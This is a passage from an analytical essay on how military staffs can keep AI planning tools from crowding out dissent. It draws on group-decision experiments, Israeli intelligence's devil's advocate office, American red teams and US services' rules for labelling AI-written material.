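| The officers write their views separately, and the colonel compares them with the AI's | 86% |

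The differences are modest, and real officers may distrust the tool, which would weaken the cascade. But the ranking supports writing first, as in the human-first rule. Similarly, Ottaviani and Sørensen find that asking human experts all at once brings out everything they know when a question starts out evenly balanced.

If the AI's slide is already on the screen, the colonel should start with whoever knows most about the plan's weakest assumption. Calling first on a lieutenant with no special knowledge would accomplish nothing. Suppose the logistics officer's report on the road is right 90% of the time, so it favors the south by 9 to 1. Combined with the tool's 4 to 1 the other way, that leaves odds of 9 to 4 for the south, close enough for the next officer's opinion to matter again.

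A better briefing would keep the slide back and run in this order:

1. The executive officer restates the mission and names the possible sites. No slide shows a recommendation.
2. The section heads present the facts on the pages they wrote before the AI tool opened, starting with the lowest in rank. They read from the page because most of them will have seen the AI's answer by then.
3. In the same order, they say which site they favoured when they wrote the page and whether they have changed their minds.
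4. The operations officer and the executive officer give their views.
5. An officer who has checked the AI's option presents it. Each section head then names anything in it that conflicts with what the section knows, and says what should change.
6. The colonel speaks last, answers each objection and decides.

The replies at step 5 matter because a polished recommendation could influence the colonel too much if it came last. They also help with the opposite risk, that the staff will dismiss a good AI option after committing to their own. Reading the prepared pages aloud from junior to senior matters less than writing them, but it still lets a new captain speak before two more senior officers have called the northern site obvious.

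Having juniors speak first fails if the colonel studied the AI's recommendation the night before and lets it show in the questions, much as the captain's story influenced Fabre's students. So the colonel should also wait until step 5 to see the AI's option. The colonel's answers at step 6 are a lesson from aviation. On Flight 173, a crew member spoke up in time, but the captain never told him why fifteen more minutes would be safe.

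Giving five sections two minutes each would add about ten minutes to the briefing. If the colonel has only five minutes in total, the officer responsible for the plan's most fragile fact should speak before the slide goes up. For the northern crossing, that is the logistics officer.

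## Anonymous and AI-written dissent in an experiment with junior members

Even when juniors speak first, the logistics captain has to object by name in front of a colonel who may like the plan. The staff could instead collect objections anonymously or have an AI raise them. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested both ideas in online groups of three seniors and a junior. Juniors were more satisfied when an AI raised its own objections, but felt less safe when it passed on the juniors' objections.

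### Three seniors and a junior

Lee and colleagues recruited 96 Koreans, with an average age of 27, and divided them into 24 groups of four. They randomly picked one member of each group to be the junior. The three seniors would decide at the end whether the junior earned a bonus. A label on every chat message showed whether a senior, the junior or the AI had posted it.

Each group had 20 minutes to choose a team leader for promotion and another 20 to choose a contractor. Both tasks offered a safe option, a bold one and an unattractive compromise. Seniors had instructions to protect the company's stability and juniors had instructions to prove their worth with a bold decision, so the junior usually began as a minority of one. No AI recommended an option, so the experiment concerns pressure from rank and from being outnumbered, not anchoring on an AI's answer.

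Every group did one task without AI and the other with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o:

- In 12 groups, the AI posted a counterargument to the emerging majority view after every eight messages. It first agreed with something people had said, then gently asked a question.
- In the other 12, the junior could also send the AI private messages. The AI reworded these objections and posted them as its own opinion. It also kept posting its own counterarguments, so that the seniors couldn't tell which objections came from the junior. They did not know that the private channel existed.

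The second design tries to fix a problem with suggestion boxes, which is that an unsigned objection still shows that somebody in the room disagrees. In a group with one junior, that may be enough to identify the author. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), written before the experiment, predicted that passing objections through the AI would make juniors feel safer.

### What happened to the juniors

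After each task, participants rated statements from 1 to 7. Only one statement, "I feel comfortable expressing my opinions in this group," measured psychological safety. Lee and colleagues estimated the effect of each design with a statistical model that accounts for participants' different starting levels and gives less weight to extreme answers.

| Junior's rating, 1 to 7 | Average without AI | Estimated change when the AI posted its own objections | Estimated change when it also relayed the junior's |
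|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable expressing opinions | 4.25 | −0.01 | −1.40 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | −0.53 | +0.96 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | +0.89 | −1.08 |
| Influenced the outcome | 3.54 | +0.43 | −1.24 |
| Satisfied with the outcome | 3.83 | +1.17 | −0.63 |

All the changes in the table are statistically significant except the first and fourth in the third column. The two smallest significant changes, −0.53 and −0.63, are weak evidence because the experiment compared 14 ratings across two designs, so one or two such results would probably appear by chance. The seniors' ratings changed much less.

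Lee and colleagues also describe the private channel as increasing juniors' participation, but juniors sent about 15 messages with or without it. They typed more, averaging 709 characters compared with 578 without AI, but this difference was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Some of the extra typing may have been the private messages themselves.

The psychological safety results for each design come from only 12 juniors. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) had already reported an experiment with 12 groups and AI counterarguments. Its averages for that condition are identical to those in the 2026 paper, so it appears to report the same data, not an independent replication. It also gives those juniors' average comfort without AI, 3.67. The average for all 24 juniors was 4.25, so the 12 who later used the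 private channel must have started at about 4.83.

Comfort rose from 3.67 to 4.08 in one set of juniors, a change that could easily be chance, and fell from 4.83 to 3.17 in the other. Some of that fall may have happened because the second set happened to start unusually high. The final ratings, 4.08 and 3.17, differ by only slightly more than the standard error of the difference, which is about 0.76. The private channel probably made juniors less comfortable, since many of their other ratings fell too, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

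### Why hiding the author backfired

In interviews, seniors admitted paying little attention to the AI. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Lee and colleagues think this explains most of the difference between the designs. Nobody was hurt when the seniors ignored the AI's own counterargument, but when the AI relayed a junior's objection, the junior recognized it and watched three people ignore it. The seniors couldn't soften this by acknowledging the junior's point, because they didn't know the junior had made one.

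The relay also took some control away from juniors. They had to follow the discussion, decide what to tell the AI and then wait for its next turn, by which time the conversation might have moved on. One complained that the AI had put an idea too formally. Another wondered who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision.

Another possible explanation is that the trouble arose because the seniors didn't know about the channel. If they had known that some of the AI's messages came from the junior, they might have taken all of them more seriously, but they might also have spent the discussion guessing which ones the junior had written. The experiment can't settle this, and a headquarters could hardly keep such a channel secret from the colonel for long.

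The experiment also does not show whether either design improved decisions, because the tasks had no right answer. The objections reached the people who decided but seldom changed the choice, and groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time. One junior said that if the outcome was going to be the same, it was better to decide without the AI.

The juniors were strangers playing a role for 20 minutes, with a small bonus at stake. A captain's next assignment can depend on the colonel, so captains would be more drawn to a channel that hides their identity and more used to being ignored. Korean groups may also treat rank differently from American ones, although military staffs are also very hierarchical. The juniors differed from the seniors mainly in the preferences their instructions gave them, whereas the logistics officer knows a road's weight limit, which seniors can dismiss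 less easily than a preference for bold choices.

### AI devil's advocates that argue with an AI

An older experiment, reported in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), did measure accuracy. Its 350 participants, mostly in groups of three, predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member made a private prediction before seeing one from an AI called RiskComp. The group then discussed the case, and the majority's final prediction counted.

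In some groups, GPT-3.5 joined the discussion as a devil's advocate. Research suggests that people in that role struggle to argue persuasively for views they don't hold and may worry about being accepted, and Chiang and colleagues hoped that a machine would avoid both problems. They tried four versions, in which the devil's advocate opposed either RiskComp's prediction or the group's initial majority, and either posted three criticisms at the start or replied throughout.

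Only the version that opposed RiskComp and kept replying made groups significantly more accurate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269), probably around six percentage points. The evidence is thin because, with four versions to test, the chance that at least one would pass the usual threshold by luck is nearly one in five. Opposing the majority had no significant effect.

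Chiang and colleagues had deliberately trained RiskComp on data that left out Black defendants with few prior crimes, and it was only 48% accurate for them. The devil's advocate helped mainly with the other defendants. This is discouraging for a headquarters, where the worst errors are likely to come when a planning tool is used in a situation unlike its training data. But GPT-3.5 is weak by today's standards, and a current model might catch more errors.

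The groups with the most effective devil's advocate were the most accurate, but they rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. So the higher satisfaction of Lee's junior members doesn't show that decisions improved. A commander who surveys the staff after trying such a tool might drop the more effective version.

The result also suggests that an AI critic in a headquarters should challenge the planning tool's recommendation. If four sections have already adopted the northern crossing because the tool proposed it, an objection to the recommendation weakens their reason for agreeing. However, the critic would need information that the tool lacked, such as the road report.

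### A later test with GPT-5

The most encouraging evidence comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), in which 138 groups of three did a hidden-profile task, choosing the best of three candidates for a faculty job. GPT-5 watched the chat without access to the candidates' ratings. When it judged that a message would help, it summarised the discussion, nudged a quiet member or argued for an alternative. In some groups it wrote to everyone, and in others each member had a private assistant.

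Without AI, 15 of 46 groups (33%) chose the best candidate. With either kind of assistant, 26 of 46 did (57%). The GPT-4o facilitator described earlier drew out more facts but didn't improve decisions. The newer model and better timing may both have helped here. The task was also simpler, because the instructions said that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings.

The experiment provides limited evidence about dissent. Almost every group got summaries and most got a devil's advocate message, so the experiment can't show which of them worked. A group also counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. The AI made unanimous votes much more likely, so part of the gain may come from groups in which two members would have been right anyway and the third now joined them. The members were also equals, and in a brigade a similar assistant could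 make a captain more likely to agree with a colonel.

Other researchers have since applied the idea to design work. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) examines how sustained argument with an AI affects novice designers' proposals. None of these later experiments repeats Lee's comparison, so the evidence that relayed objections make juniors feel worse still comes from one set of groups.

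### Older ways to collect opinions without names

Organisations were separating opinions from their authors long before language models. Three methods are common, and they hide different things.

In the nominal group technique, people sit together and first write down their ideas in silence. Each then reads out one idea at a time, the group discusses the list, and everyone ranks the options privately. Like the human-first rule, the method mainly protects independence. Only the ranking is secret, so a captain who objects still has to read out the objection.

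In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s for forecasting, experts answer a questionnaire separately. A coordinator sends back a summary of the answers, often with reasons, and the experts revise theirs over several rounds without learning who said what. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups had usually beaten both ordinary discussion and a simple average of separate answers, but had not consistently beaten other structured methods. It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from anonymity, because the experts also had to answer before seeing other views and then reconsider their answers.

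Group-support software, which became popular with researchers in the 1980s, lets people in a meeting type comments at the same time, with or without names, so experiments that use it can better isolate the effect of anonymity. Tom Postmes and Martin Lea combined the results of a dozen such experiments in 2000 and found that anonymity's only reliable effect was to produce more contributions, especially critical ones. It did not reliably improve decisions. The extra typing by Lee's juniors, if it was a real effect, fits this pattern.

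The nominal group technique would be easiest for a brigade staff to use, because it needs only paper and perhaps half an hour. Delphi needs several rounds and a neutral coordinator, so it suits a corps planning months ahead better than a brigade with 23 hours to write an order.

### Why a small staff can guess the author

Lee and colleagues note that anonymous feedback often fails in small groups because an unusual opinion reveals who holds it. In the brigade, suppose the colonel reads an unsigned note saying that the northern road cannot carry the bridge trucks. Any of five section heads could have written it, but the colonel thinks the logistics officer is 20 times as likely to know this as each of the other four. The chance that the logistics officer wrote it is then

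20 / (20 + 4) ≈ 83%

If the officer writes only that the staff should look harder at the southern site, each of the five has a 20% chance of being the author. So anonymity works well for vague objections but badly for specific ones, because facts that only one officer knows, which a staff most needs to hear, identify the author.

Rewording by an AI removes a writer's style but leaves the fact being reported. The AI's own counterarguments can hide a dissenter only if the AI could have produced the objection itself. That was plausible in Lee's experiment, where anyone could argue for the bolder option. It isn't plausible for a road report that nobody entered into the tool, because everyone would know that a person had supplied it.

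### What the commander loses

A colonel who gets a signed objection can ask its author which trucks it refers to, who measured the road, and whether engineers could strengthen the road by morning. If the objection is unsigned, the colonel can't ask these questions or tell how much the author knows.

In the earlier crossing example, a signed report from the logistics officer changed the planning tool's odds of 4 to 1 for the north into 9 to 4 for the south. If the colonel doesn't know who made the same claim and treats it as the opinion of an average officer, who is right 70% of the time, the odds are still 12 to 7 for the north and the plan doesn't change.

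The colonel might guess who wrote the note and give it full weight, but then it is no longer anonymous. Citing evidence that someone can check, such as the road report's date and where to find it, can partly avoid this problem. Anonymous complaints about misconduct have an advantage because an investigator has time to gather evidence afterwards, whereas a plan may be hours from becoming an order.

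A go-between would help with questions. The deputy commander could take objections in confidence, put them to the colonel and bring back the answers. The officer then has to trust only one person rather than everyone in the room, and the colonel at least learns that the objection comes from someone in a position to know. This fails if the deputy is the plan's main supporter.

Anonymity is more useful for finding out whether doubts exist. Before the colonel chooses a site, thirty members of the staff could each anonymously estimate the chance that the northern crossing will succeed. With thirty people, nobody can trace an estimate to the person who gave it, as long as the system doesn't sort the estimates by section. If a third of the staff polled put the chance below 50%, the colonel knows to stop and ask for reasons. The poll takes about two minutes and works best before anyone has seen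 the AI's recommendation.

An AI critic can then make it easier to give those reasons openly. Lee and colleagues suggest that the AI ask the group, before a vote, which risk an option increases and how the group will manage it. If the AI asked this about the northern crossing, the logistics officer could answer it instead of starting an argument with the colonel. Because senior members tend to ignore such questions, Lee and colleagues also propose that each member reply briefly before the group makes its final decision. In the brigade, the officer who presents the northern option should have to answer first, and the logistics officer second, with the road report open.

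## Appointed dissenters in Israeli intelligence and American red teams

A commander can also assign someone to object. If the colonel orders an officer to argue against the northern crossing, that officer can sign the objection, answer questions about it and return to normal duties without seeming disloyal. Janis called such a person a devil's advocate, after the nickname of a Catholic Church official who argued against candidates for sainthood. Israel's military intelligence has had a permanent office for arguing the opposing case since the 1970s.

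### An office for the opposite view

Egypt and Syria surprised Israel on 6 October 1973, although Israel had excellent spies. Uri Bar-Joseph's *Between Two Failures* recounts that these spies had reported President Sadat's decision to fight without waiting for new weapons. The head of Israel's military intelligence still believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft that could counter the Israeli air force. When Egyptian troops gathered at the Suez Canal, his analysts explained the buildup as an exercise. Israelis call a fixed belief of this kind a *konseptzia*, or conception.

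In 1974, after an official inquiry, Israeli military intelligence (Aman) created a department to check and contradict its own assessments. Al Majalla translates the department's Hebrew name as Department of Control and its Aramaic nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, as "the opposite turned out to be true".

Kuperwasser's *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007) describes what the office could do. Until 2006, Kuperwasser headed Aman's research division, whose work the office criticised.

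- It regularly criticised the analysts' assessments and wrote papers arguing against them.
- It wrote about sudden, dangerous changes even when the defence establishment thought them unlikely.
- It sent its memos directly to the head of Aman and to all the major decision-makers.

Kuperwasser adds that the office's staff were experienced officers whom the analysts respected. Any analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo against their own department's conclusions, and he says senior officers did not criticise those who did. He concedes that analysts seldom wrote these memos, perhaps because the official assessment already included their views.

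The office had direct access to the top and permission to annoy people, both of which the logistics captain lacks, but it still struggled. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of a 2023 book by three Israeli writers on intelligence, describes how a department meant to unsettle people gradually loses their goodwill. Analysts take the criticism personally and leave the critics out of discussions, so the critics know less and their next paper is easier to dismiss. The office did best when the head of Aman trusted the person running it. The book recommends more conversation with the analysts and less confrontation, which would help with access but might also make the office too comfortable.

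In Maarachot's *The Devil's Advocate*, Colonel Shlomo Kashi recalls that opponents attacked the office's arguments for resting on conjecture, and that the office was much better at analysis than at persuasion. The book rejects judging the office by how often it was right, because if it were right more often than the analysts, the army should replace them with it. Its job is to make analysts defend their assumptions. That seems reasonable, but it makes it hard to show that the office is failing.

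### The warnings before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, thousands of Hamas fighters broke out of Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) reports that the army, in a summary of its own inquiries, acknowledged it had wrongly assumed Hamas was neither interested in a large-scale war nor preparing for one. The Jerusalem Post reports that Israel as a whole, including the army, the security service and the government, had failed to consider a mass invasion. A later panel of inquiry concluded that the intelligence Israel already held "could and should have led to an alert", according to the official summary quoted by JNS.

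The army investigated itself and has released much of what it found only in summary. It disciplined senior officers in late 2025, and DW reported at the time that the government had not opened a national inquiry.

Much less is certain about what the devil's advocate office did that September. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a Channel 12 report based on a letter that the head of the office wrote on 3 December, two months after the attack. He recalled arguing that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, in two notes sent to army and government decision-makers on 21 and 26 September. He also recalled making the same argument aloud on 26 and 27 September, the second time before the head of military intelligence.

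His account is more credible because anyone inside the system could easily check the dates and the wide distribution. But he was describing his own foresight after a disaster. In a later chapter on the "perfect storm" behind the failure, Kuperwasser writes that it is not known whether the office ever published a view on Gaza that differed from the analysts', and that if it did, it influenced nobody. Wyss (2024), in *The October 7 Attack*, cautions that several early "facts" about the failure later proved doubtful or false.

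If the letter is accurate, the officer's reasons were mainly political: Israel was moving closer to Saudi Arabia, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was recovering. Channel 12's headline quotes him as having imagined terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts. A general who fully believed him might have put more guards on the fence without preparing for an invasion.

Other people had evidence of the invasion itself. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) draws on Israeli press reports about a sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. She emailed the intelligence chief of the Gaza Division and other officers that Hamas had rehearsed an attack plan that Israel had captured, and a lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me." On these accounts, the office could reach the generals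 but had only a broad argument, while the sergeant had specific evidence but reached only a few officers. This was a hidden profile, and nobody combined her evidence with the office's access.

The sergeant could have written a "different opinion" memo. Kuperwasser traces this procedure to a lieutenant whose warnings his superiors ignored in 1973, and says Unit 8200 treated writing such memos as a duty. By his account, nobody filed one before the attack. He believes a memo would have reached senior officers and required an answer. It might have, but one senior officer had just dismissed her warning, so she had reason to doubt that a memo would help.

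Kuperwasser reports that about two weeks before the attack, the general commanding the south asked Aman to re-examine its assessment of Hamas. Aman gave the task to the head of the Palestinian section in its research division rather than to the devil's advocate office. He found no reason to change the assessment. The brigade would make the same mistake if the colonel doubted the northern crossing and asked the plans section to check its own work.

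### Why an objection on orders counts for less

Hanauer and Connell report that by 2023 the office consisted of one civilian and a few reservists, too few to test assessments of every threat Israel faces. But they doubt that any number of staff could have persuaded leaders who would not accept evidence against the prevailing view. Kuperwasser instead attributes the office's decline to readers knowing that the opposite view it presented was not necessarily its own.

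A little arithmetic shows why that matters. Suppose the colonel thinks there is a 20% chance that a plan has a serious flaw. An officer who speaks up freely objects to 60% of flawed plans and 10% of sound ones. When that officer objects, the chance of a flaw becomes

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%

An officer ordered to object to every plan objects to the sound ones too, so the chance stays at 20%. The colonel learns nothing from the fact that the officer objected and has to judge the objection on its merits, which takes time and attention that a busy commander may not give.

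The office could recover some of this by stating its own belief separately from the argument. A paper might make the strongest case that Hamas was about to attack, then add that its writers put the chance at 5%, or at 50%. A reader who saw 50% would know the paper was not a routine exercise. The writers would also build up a record, though it would take years to tell whether their estimates were any good.

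Ofer Shelah argues in *The Question Isn't What the Room Looks Like but How People Talk in It* that Israel has repeatedly responded to intelligence failures by reorganising, while rigid hierarchy and conformity survived each reform. This is probably too hard on dissent offices themselves, since no one can count the errors they prevented, although they can't make a general curious about opposing views.

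### American red teams

In the United States, groups appointed to challenge a plan are usually called red teams, and they often do so by taking the opponent's view. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, set up the agency's Red Cell just after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and told it to think differently from the regular analysts. In one of two memos that WikiLeaks published in 2010, the cell considered what would happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. The cell did not have to think this scenario likely to write about it, and its readers knew that.

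In 2004 Congress made the practice general by requiring the intelligence agencies to have a process for alternative analysis. The best-known later case came in 2011, when a team from the National Counterterrorism Center reviewed the evidence that Osama bin Laden lived in a house in Abbottabad. The team was separate from the CIA analysts who had found the house. Its lowest estimate of the probability that he was there was about 40%, far below that of the CIA's most confident analysts. President Obama heard the range of estimates and ordered the raid anyway. The review was still useful because he knew how uncertain bin Laden's presence was when he took the risk.

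The Army opened its own school, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in 2004. Its longest course took eighteen weeks. Much of the teaching covered how to run a discussion. Students wrote down their own answers before sharing them, scored one another's ideas anonymously, and imagined that a plan had already failed and explained why. These methods closely resemble the human-first rule and the anonymous poll, and a staff can use them without a separate team.

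The Army has since closed the school. Its handbook is still in circulation, so an interested officer in 2026 can learn the methods, but the school no longer supplies graduates whose job is to apply them. The Red Cell's standing is harder to judge from outside because the CIA publishes almost nothing about its work.

Micah Zenko interviewed practitioners across government and business for his book *Red Team* (2015). They thought a red team needs a boss who wants it and will act on bad news. It should be independent of the people it criticises but know the organisation from inside, and its members need enough tact to remain welcome. Zenko also advises organisations to use red teams sparingly, because constant criticism is exhausting.

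Aman's office seems to have had access and independence in September 2023, but it lacked a boss willing to listen, which no regulation can provide. Advice from people who run red teams for a living is also biased, since they will tend to blame failures on the commander.

### Do the techniques work?

Red teaming and devil's advocacy are structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to keep analysts from settling on an answer too early. In "What if?" analysis, another of these techniques, analysts assume that a surprising event, such as a large Hamas invasion, has happened and work backwards to the signs that would have come before it. Hanauer and Connell think such techniques would have given Israeli analysts a way to argue against the prevailing view. They cite a review by RAND, a research organisation, which found that intelligence reports using the techniques covered a broader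 range of outcomes than other reports.

A broader range is worth having, but it does not show that the reports were more accurate. Analysts who choose to use the techniques may also already be more careful. A 2019 experiment by Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel was a stronger test because it randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to use, or not use, the analysis of competing hypotheses. In this technique, analysts list several explanations and check each piece of evidence against all of them. The trained analysts did not follow every step. The evidence that the technique reduced their bias was mixed, and the technique may have made their judgments less consistent.

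Kuperwasser's account suggests that comparing explanations also can't help much when analysts have already excluded the right one. He writes that Aman's analysts occasionally used this technique but had ruled out a broad ground attack from Gaza.

### Assigned critics in the laboratory

Assigned critics look more effective in experiments than in Israel's experience. In one of the standard studies, published in 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had groups of MBA students work on a business case by one of three methods. Some groups sought consensus. Others used devil's advocacy, in which part of the group criticised the plan that the rest had produced. The remaining groups used dialectical inquiry, in which part of the group built a counterplan from opposite assumptions. Both kinds of assigned conflict led to better recommendations than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry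 brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. However, the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were more eager to keep working together.

In 1990 Charles Schwenk combined the results of such experiments in a meta-analysis. People made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after receiving only an expert's recommendation. The advantage of dialectical inquiry over the expert was less clear. The expert condition most resembles a staff looking at an AI tool's northern plan, because both involve a single confident recommendation and no criticism. On this evidence, having an assigned critic is better than having none.

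Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001) later compared groups that had a genuine dissenter with groups that had one of three kinds of assigned devil's advocate. The groups with a genuine dissenter produced more and better solutions than those with any kind of devil's advocate, even one who was known to really hold the view they argued for. In a related experiment that year, people who heard a devil's advocate came up with more thoughts supporting what they already believed, perhaps because they felt they had considered the other side.

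Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) compared real disagreement with devil's advocacy in an experiment with 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies. In each group of three, either all the members preferred the same option or one disagreed with the other two. Half the groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. The researchers looked at which further information each group asked for, since groups tend to request material that supports their choice. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent this, apparently by making the groups less confident.

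These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers compared the assigned critic with different things. Schweiger and Schwenk found that groups did better with an assigned critic than with none, while Nemeth and Schulz-Hardt each found that an assigned critic was less effective than a real dissenter. Nemeth counted ideas, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues looked at requests for information, so neither experiment shows that authentic dissent would have produced a better plan. The later study of groups choosing a pilot, described earlier, does show that benefit, at least among students.

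The volunteers in these experiments had no superior officer present and lost nothing by disagreeing, whereas a captain who disagrees with a colonel might. A commander can quickly appoint a devil's advocate but can't order anyone to actually disagree. Where rank keeps real dissenters quiet, an assigned critic may be the only dissenter the staff hears.

### George Ball and the domesticated dissenter

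George Ball held the second- and third-ranking posts in the State Department under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, and he opposed sending American troops to fight in Vietnam. In October 1964 he wrote a 67-page memo questioning the assumptions behind the policy. Johnson did not read it until early the next year, when he was already deciding to bomb North Vietnam. In July 1965 Johnson invited Ball to argue his case before the other advisers, and Ball told him the United States could not win. A week later Johnson announced an increase in American forces from 75,000 to 125,000.

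James Thomson, who had worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House, described this process in a 1968 essay in *The Atlantic* and called it the domestication of dissenters. Once Ball had made his doubts known, his colleagues encouraged him to serve as their in-house devil's advocate and asked him to speak from time to time. This let Ball feel that he had fought for what was right and let his colleagues feel that they had heard the other side, while the escalation continued. According to Thomson, Johnson greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing", a sign that people already expected his objections.

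Ball resented being called the devil's advocate. In his memoirs he explained that Johnson used the label so that outsiders who heard about his opposition would not conclude that the government was divided. Ball believed his objections, but the label made him seem to be playing a role. By the arithmetic above, that would have made his objections much less informative.

Thomson's account could fit any adviser who loses an argument, since they all look domesticated afterwards. Johnson questioned Ball closely in July 1965, and he may have understood Ball's case but feared the consequences of withdrawal more. A better test of domestication is whether anyone could have said in advance what would change the president's mind, because if nothing could, he heard Ball only as a courtesy.

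A brigade could fall into the same habit. Suppose the logistics officer raises concerns about the roads in every planning meeting, and the colonel always thanks "our resident pessimist". After the fifth time, the staff will politely ignore a warning that the northern road can't carry the bridge trucks.

### What a red team needs to challenge an AI's option

Aman's office already could not read everything the analysts wrote. The book on its history, as INSS describes it, predicts that this gap will widen as analysts rely more on automated results that the reviewers lack the technical skill to check. An AI planning tool widens it further because it can write plans much faster than a red team can examine them. If an officer needs two hours to check one course of action properly and the tool produces ten, checking them all takes 20 hours, nearly all of the 23 hours that the brigade at Fort Polk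 spent on an order.

So the red team should concentrate on the option the staff is about to recommend and the assumptions it depends on most. Two officers from outside the plans section could do this in about an hour if they have more to work from than the finished plan.

A red team first needs a list of the documents the tool was given, with each one's date and the section that supplied it. If the list contains only the division's order, a map and a route survey from last spring, the red team can see within minutes that nobody has given the tool a current report on the northern road. Bar-Joseph describes a similar gap on a much larger scale. Israeli intelligence had a secret collection system against Hamas that was so good that people stopped looking elsewhere. The army itself found that reliance on this system caused other kinds of intelligence to lose much of their weight in Israeli intelligence's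 warnings.

The red team also needs the exact prompts the planner typed and the answers the planner discarded. If the planner asked for the fastest crossing, the tool's choice of the northern crossing answers only that question, not which crossing is most likely to get the bridge over the river. The red team can rerun the request and change one thing at a time, such as asking for the safest crossing or assuming that the trucks arrive six hours late. If the delay changes the recommendation from north to south, the staff knows that the plan depends on the road and can send somebody to inspect it. Running the original request several times would also show whether the answer stays the same.

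As with the staff college's rerun wargame, these runs show what the recommendation depends on, not whether the road will hold.

The red team can do some of its work without a computer. It can use the "What if?" technique to imagine the morning after the crossing, with infantry on the far bank and no bridge, and write down how that happened. The officers should do this before they read the AI's reasoning. The logistics officer would probably fill half a page in ten minutes.

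The red team's hour has to come before the commander chooses, ideally as the staff finishes developing its courses of action. A red team that reports after the approval briefing is asking the colonel to reverse a decision in public. A fast operation may not leave a full hour, but two people could still spend fifteen minutes checking only the list of inputs, where they would notice that the road report was missing.

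If the section heads have written their own options before opening the tool, the colonel can look there for an officer who favoured the south. Putting that officer on the red team gives the staff a critic who actually disagrees. The colonel should introduce the officer as someone who reached a different conclusion and avoid the title of devil's advocate, given what it did to Ball and how little it achieved even for sincere advocates in Nemeth's experiment. The job should pass to someone else for the next plan.

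Finally, the colonel can say beforehand what would change the decision, for example that the brigade will cross in the south if the northern road can't take the bridge trucks by midnight. The red team then has to establish a fact rather than win an argument against a fluent plan and a superior officer. Aman did something similar after 1973, when it drew up lists of enemy actions that obliged it to issue a warning even if somebody had an innocent explanation for them. Kuperwasser writes that, as far as he knows, the lists had been out of use for a long time by October 2023.

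## Labelling what the AI wrote in a briefing

A red team can trace what went into an AI's plan, but most people at the briefing see only the finished slide. A provenance label shows everyone some of that history by marking what the AI produced. The US Army and Marine Corps already expect their staffs to use labels. But an "AI-generated" tag would do little to help the logistics officer, and experiments suggest that planners have a reason to leave it off.

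### What the American services require

Leonel Garciga, the U.S. Army's chief information officer, issued the *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* on 27 June 2024. Under the guidance, users should "label any document that was created—in whole or in part" with the output of generative AI. They decide for themselves whether to add a citation, depending partly on how much transparency matters for the task. Garciga prescribed no wording for the label, so a footer reading "AI-assisted" would seem to comply.

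*United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (4 December 2024) makes users responsible for labelling documents that contain AI-written material and leaves citations to their discretion. *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), issued when the Corps opened GenAI.mil to all Marines, makes them accountable for checking the platform's output but adds no labelling rule.

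The rules for labelling AI use are more specific for pictures than for planning. ExecutiveGov reports a Defense Department instruction to cite any use of generative AI in creating or editing public-affairs images. Under the U.S. Marine Corps' *MARADMIN 635/24* (2024), communication staff note AI adjustments in both the caption and the file's metadata, even for a basic colour correction. Air University's *Disclosing and Citing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Air Force Writing* proposes a stricter rule for Air Force documents, under which writers would disclose AI use, certify that the generated information is accurate and cite every generated passage.

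The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025) also requires the owners of AI systems to keep users' prompts and the AI's answers as official records. The brigade's whole exchange about the northern crossing should therefore be saved. But the requirement is meant for record-keeping and public requests for information, and nobody has to show the exchange to the colonel.

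### What intelligence analysts have to show

American intelligence agencies have more demanding rules, which they first wrote for human analysts. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies. The director signed it on 2 January 2015. Three of its requirements would suit a plan as well as an intelligence report:

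- Analysts separate information from their own assumptions and judgments. When an assumption is the "linchpin of an argument", they state it and explain what follows if it is wrong.
- They can express likelihood only on a fixed scale, on which "likely" and "probably" both mean 55% to 80%. If they also give a confidence level, which concerns how good the basis for the judgment is, they put it in a separate sentence.
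- They bring significant differences between analysts' judgments to the reader's attention.

Under these rules, an officer could write that the bridge will probably be up by dawn, then add that confidence is low because nobody has inspected the northern road since spring. If a planning tool writes only "likely to succeed", the colonel can't tell whether the remaining doubt comes from the enemy or from poor information about the road.

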